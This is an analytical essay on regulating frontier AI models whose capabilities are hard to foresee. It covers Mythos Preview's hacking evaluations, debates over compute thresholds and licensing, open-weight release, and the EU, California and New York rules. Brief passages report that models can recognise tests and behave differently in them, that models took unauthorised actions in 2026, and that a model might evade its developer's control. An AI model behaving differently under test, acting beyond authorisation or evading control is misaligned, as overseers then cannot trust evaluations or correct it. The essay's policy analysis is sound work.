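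Standard tests were not enough to measure Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The model solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, on every attempt. A perfect score does not show how much harder a problem the model could have solved. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough to measure it. Anthropic's researchers learned more by testing the model on real software, where it found a flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

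The system card also describes "oversights" late in the evaluation that could have led the company to underestimate the model's capabilities. Employees had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them, but the unauthorised actions that Anthropic reported in 2026 have more to do with how models behave than with unknown capabilities.

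AISI's first published results came from an earlier checkpoint. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That difference could be luck with so few attempts, but the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never completed it. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time.

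The AISI post does not specify which checkpoint Anthropic's partners received, but Epoch AI reports that it was the stronger one and that some early benchmark results came from the weaker one. The weaker checkpoint was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which led some people to conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated. Anyone who relied on those early results would have underestimated the model that organisations were using, even though the testers had done nothing wrong.

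### What older and smaller models can do

The security company AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding flaws, argued that much of this ability was already widely available. Fort writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company tested eight small or cheap models on a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight identified it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

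AISLE gave the models a great deal of help by picking out the one function that contained the flaw, explaining that it handled data arriving over a network, and asking them to look for security problems. Mythos Preview had found the flaw by itself. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the small models worked out the full chain of errors behind it.

A follow-up test weakened the result further. AISLE gave six of the models the FreeBSD code after its developers had fixed it, and ran each model three times. Only one recognised the code as safe every time, and three reported a flaw in every run. Because those three reported a flaw whether or not there was one, they have not shown that they can recognise the real flaw.

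The experiment is still relevant to detection because it shows how much a surrounding system might add to a model's capabilities. Another program could divide up the code, have a cheap model examine each part and check the model's reports. A developer that tests an open-weight model only by itself would miss what the combination can do, and could not withdraw the model after release. Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish.

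None of these cases matches the worst outcome in the 2023 argument, in which people first discover a severe capability after a model's wide release. People discovered step-by-step reasoning after release, but it was not dangerous in itself. AISI found additional hacking ability in models that were already public when it used larger budgets, but only on test tasks. In the closest case, which Anthropic described in 2025, a criminal used Claude for a large-scale extortion scheme that would previously have required a team. Anthropic discovered the scheme after the model's public release, but its account does not establish that the capability had been unknown.

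## Does the problem justify regulating models before release?

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone found a severe capability in a model that was already public. They proposed that governments develop safety standards with outside experts and give a regulator the information and powers to enforce them. They thought self-regulation would help but probably not be enough.

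### The proposed standards

Before training a model, a developer would try to predict its capabilities, partly from smaller versions of it. During and right after training, it would test the model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. It would judge the danger against what people can already do without the model, because a model that repeats easily available instructions for a weapon adds little danger. Outside experts would also examine the model, with enough access, time and money to do it properly, since a shallow audit can give false assurance.

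The results would determine how the developer could release the model.

| Result of the assessment | What the developer may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk is very unlikely, even with later enhancements | Release without extra restrictions | A chatbot that answers primary-school questions about biology |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | Release with close monitoring and limits on who receives the parameters, for perhaps 12 months | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas |
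| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | Release with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably control | Keep the model secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

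The class for uncertain cases matters most here, because it restricts a model even though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

After release, the developer would run a lighter assessment about every three months, and before any large update, to account for new tools and techniques. It would also keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice. For the most advanced models, Anderljung and colleagues suggested avoiding large jumps in capability. A standard could cap a new model's training compute at some multiple of the compute used to train the largest model known to be safe, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. If the multiple were three and that model had used 10^26 FLOP, the next could use up to 3 × 10^26.

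Licensing was the most contentious suggestion in "Frontier AI Regulation". A licence to release a model would work like the approval of a new drug. "Frontier AI Regulation" also suggested considering a licence to develop one, because models can be stolen before release and companies use their own models internally. There are precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government. But the paper described licensing as justified only for the riskiest AI, where other approaches seemed inadequate, and said it could be an excessive burden on the models of 2023.

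### Which models to cover

A rule that applies during development has to specify which models it covers before anyone can test them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested, without firmly recommending it, a simple rule that would cover any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Probably no model had used that much compute by then, and it would have cost roughly $100 million or more. Developers plan their compute carefully, so they would know in advance whether a model would exceed the threshold. A company that can pay for that much compute can also afford to comply, and universities and small companies would be exempt.

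The authors acknowledged several weaknesses in a compute threshold. Algorithms improve, so models trained with less compute than the threshold become more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, every year. Someone could also download an open-weight model from just below the threshold and train it further. The authors suggested lowering the threshold automatically as efficiency improves, and placing light requirements on the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. They also expected any definition to cover many harmless models.

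Sara Hooker, one of the 24 authors, published a much harsher assessment a year later. Her *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperforms Falcon 180B, an older model more than 20 times its size.

Her objection has become stronger as developers have used more computation after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A threshold can include the computation used for later reinforcement learning, but not the computation users will need to run the model. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, for example, a higher token cap let the same models complete much longer tasks, although the computation used to train them had not changed.

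Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that regulators should use compute only as a first filter to identify models for closer examination, and use other evidence to decide which precautions a model needs. This works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers lose only the cost of some testing. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to examine.

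In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI companies rather than individual models. The rules would apply to developers based on something like their annual spending on AI research. They could also cover a company's security and its internal use of models. This approach partly addresses the unexpected capabilities problem, because a company's duties would not depend on predicting what a particular model will be able to do. But it could miss a small company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model into something dangerous.

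### Concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, replied to the white paper within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the full model inside a few companies and offer everyone else a restricted service. People with the full model would then have far more power, and others would try to buy, steal or infiltrate their way to it. He warned that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

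Howard also argued that regulating development because capabilities are unpredictable is a "non-sequitur", since a model cannot harm anyone until someone uses it. He preferred rules on high-risk uses and better protection for sensitive equipment, such as machines that print DNA. He thought wide access to powerful models would let many more experts work on defence.

Anderljung and colleagues had listed centralisation, regulatory capture and abuse of government power among the risks of their own proposal. They suggested strengthening powers against abuses of market dominance and helping smaller developers with compliance costs. Those measures might limit the harm, but they would not remove the gap in access that worries Howard.

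His point about development is weaker. Companies use their models before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, so a model can cause harm before release. His case for open access also depends on the type of danger. If a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's developers can use the same model to find and fix it. Defenders have no equally quick way to protect a population against a new pathogen.

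Power can also become concentrated without a licensing law. Anthropic decided for itself which organisations would have access to Mythos Preview. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them. A public regulator might make such decisions more accountable or protect the companies that already dominate, depending on how legislators design the rules.

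### Can licensing work?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) made a more practical objection. Criminals can ignore a licensing law, so governments would have to monitor data centres, and that becomes harder as training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of 2023, could be trained for less than $1 million. They argued that licensing would therefore gain "at most" a few years. It would also reduce competition and leave thousands of applications dependent on the same few models and their flaws.

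Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme relies on frontier models remaining expensive, and that if millions of people could build one, governments should put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks. Regulating models before release could still help, because the first model with a new dangerous capability is likely to come from a company with a large budget, which a government can find and regulate. Even if others could build a similar model within a few years, the delay could be valuable. Organisations that received Mythos Preview early used the time to fix software before attackers had a similar model, and even months were useful for that.

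### Safety and context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, questioned whether testing a model can establish that it is safe. They used the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about a deadline, and the harmful part is the web page, which the model never sees. A model could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails. They recommended placing most defences elsewhere, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous sites.

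Safety engineers have a similar tradition. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts general tests of a frontier model with the way engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts and speed limits.

Cullen O'Keefe, who also co-wrote the white paper, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some precautions belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right, and where a precaution belongs probably depends on what the model contributes. Restricting a model's ability to write plausible emails achieves little, because almost anyone can write one. But very few people can write a working exploit for a modern browser, so a model that does it well gives most attackers a skill they lack.

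The disagreement about testing is also smaller than it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to build the strongest attacks they can and warn society early about what adversaries will soon be able to do. They want independent testers to lead, because a developer that finds a danger it cannot fix has to admit that it is releasing the model anyway. Such warnings are most useful before release, which is when the white paper recommended outside scrutiny.

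### What a passed test is worth

If nobody can foresee what a model will be able to do, there is good reason to test it before release, but testers may not know what to look for, so passing the tests cannot certify that the model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and testers would find it 70% of the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. If nobody thought to look for the capability, the chance stays at 10%.

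A model can also pass its developer's tests and then fail in use. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) cites a sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic. The tool did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

A failed test is therefore a strong reason to hold a model back, while a passed test is a weaker reason to release it. The white paper partly addresses this by proposing that models with uncertain risks be monitored for about a year. But a year can be too short. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to its first outside users in June 2020, and the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting appeared about 19 months later, in January 2022.

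People who accept this limit still disagree about what to do. One response is staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group, watches what they do with it and widens access gradually. It relies on the developer keeping control of the model and noticing the danger while few people have access.

The other response is to prepare society for capabilities that escape control. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond making models behave well and limiting their spread. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and argue that it "must become central". This could mean patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the white paper also supported. Such measures work even against models no regulator knows about,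 but they take time and require someone to anticipate the type of attack.

The choice depends largely on how long a dangerous capability stays with a few developers. Controlling access is much more useful if rivals need years to reproduce the capability. If they need only months, it achieves little unless defenders use that time well. The two approaches can also support each other, as they did when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to software maintainers first. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found that people who expect superintelligence soon and people who doubt it both support transparency from developers and independent audits.

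### Open-weight models

Open-weight release is the hardest case because most remedies for a missed capability require someone to control the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record how people use it, suspend accounts and switch it off. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Nobody could carry out such an order for a model that people have already downloaded.

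A remaining risk of 3% is therefore more serious for an open-weight model. If the testers were wrong, the danger is permanent, and users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. With a hosted model, the danger lasts only until someone notices and the company acts.

Anderljung and colleagues recognised that open models have large benefits, because they make AI cheaper and allow academic research that helps the public hold developers to account. They compared delaying the release of the most capable models to security researchers' practice of keeping a flaw secret until the affected company has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because a patch closes a particular flaw, whereas nobody knows when a model's last dangerous capability has been found.

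Narayanan and Kapoor would instead judge an open model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. In work with a larger group, they found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but a substantial risk of non-consensual intimate images. The finding about software predates the hacking abilities of 2026, so it is weak evidence about a current model. The method is also weak when many developers release models in turn, because each new model may add only a little danger to the one before while the total grows a great deal.

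### The rules so far

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators the strongest powers of any rules now in place. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in detail how developers can comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended, takes effect in January 2027.

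At the federal level, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. But it creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

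| | Who is covered before capabilities are known? | What must happen before release? | What must happen afterwards? | Who can stop or withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Models above 10^25 FLOP, plus others the Commission designates | Risk assessment and adversarial testing; under the Code, usually outside evaluators too | Continued risk assessment and reports of serious incidents | The Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall |
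| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | A published report; large companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer; the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same large developers as in California | Similar disclosures | Incident reports within 72 hours | The developer; the state can seek fines |
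| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls and audits, with standards still to come | Internal monitoring and outside reviews | The developer |

None of these rules includes the white paper's most contentious suggestion, a requirement for a government licence before release. New York came closest to a ban with the legislature's original bill, which would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

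The rules also differ in how well they deal with dangers that nobody has named. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a set of particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control, and large companies write their own frameworks for assessing them. A company could follow its framework and still miss a capability that the framework doesn't cover. The EU's Code also lists particular risks, but developers who follow it also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. The EU AI Act's lower threshold also covers more models. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, even the Commission can only limit its further distribution.

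The accord relies most heavily on the companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that at the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but the audit will reveal an unknown capability only if those procedures include a serious search for one.

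Dario Amodei has proposed going much further. He earlier argued for starting with transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which would produce the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that this was too slow for someone who expected powerful AI within one or two years. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that testers had time to study it first. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", much the same charge Howard made against licensing in 2023.
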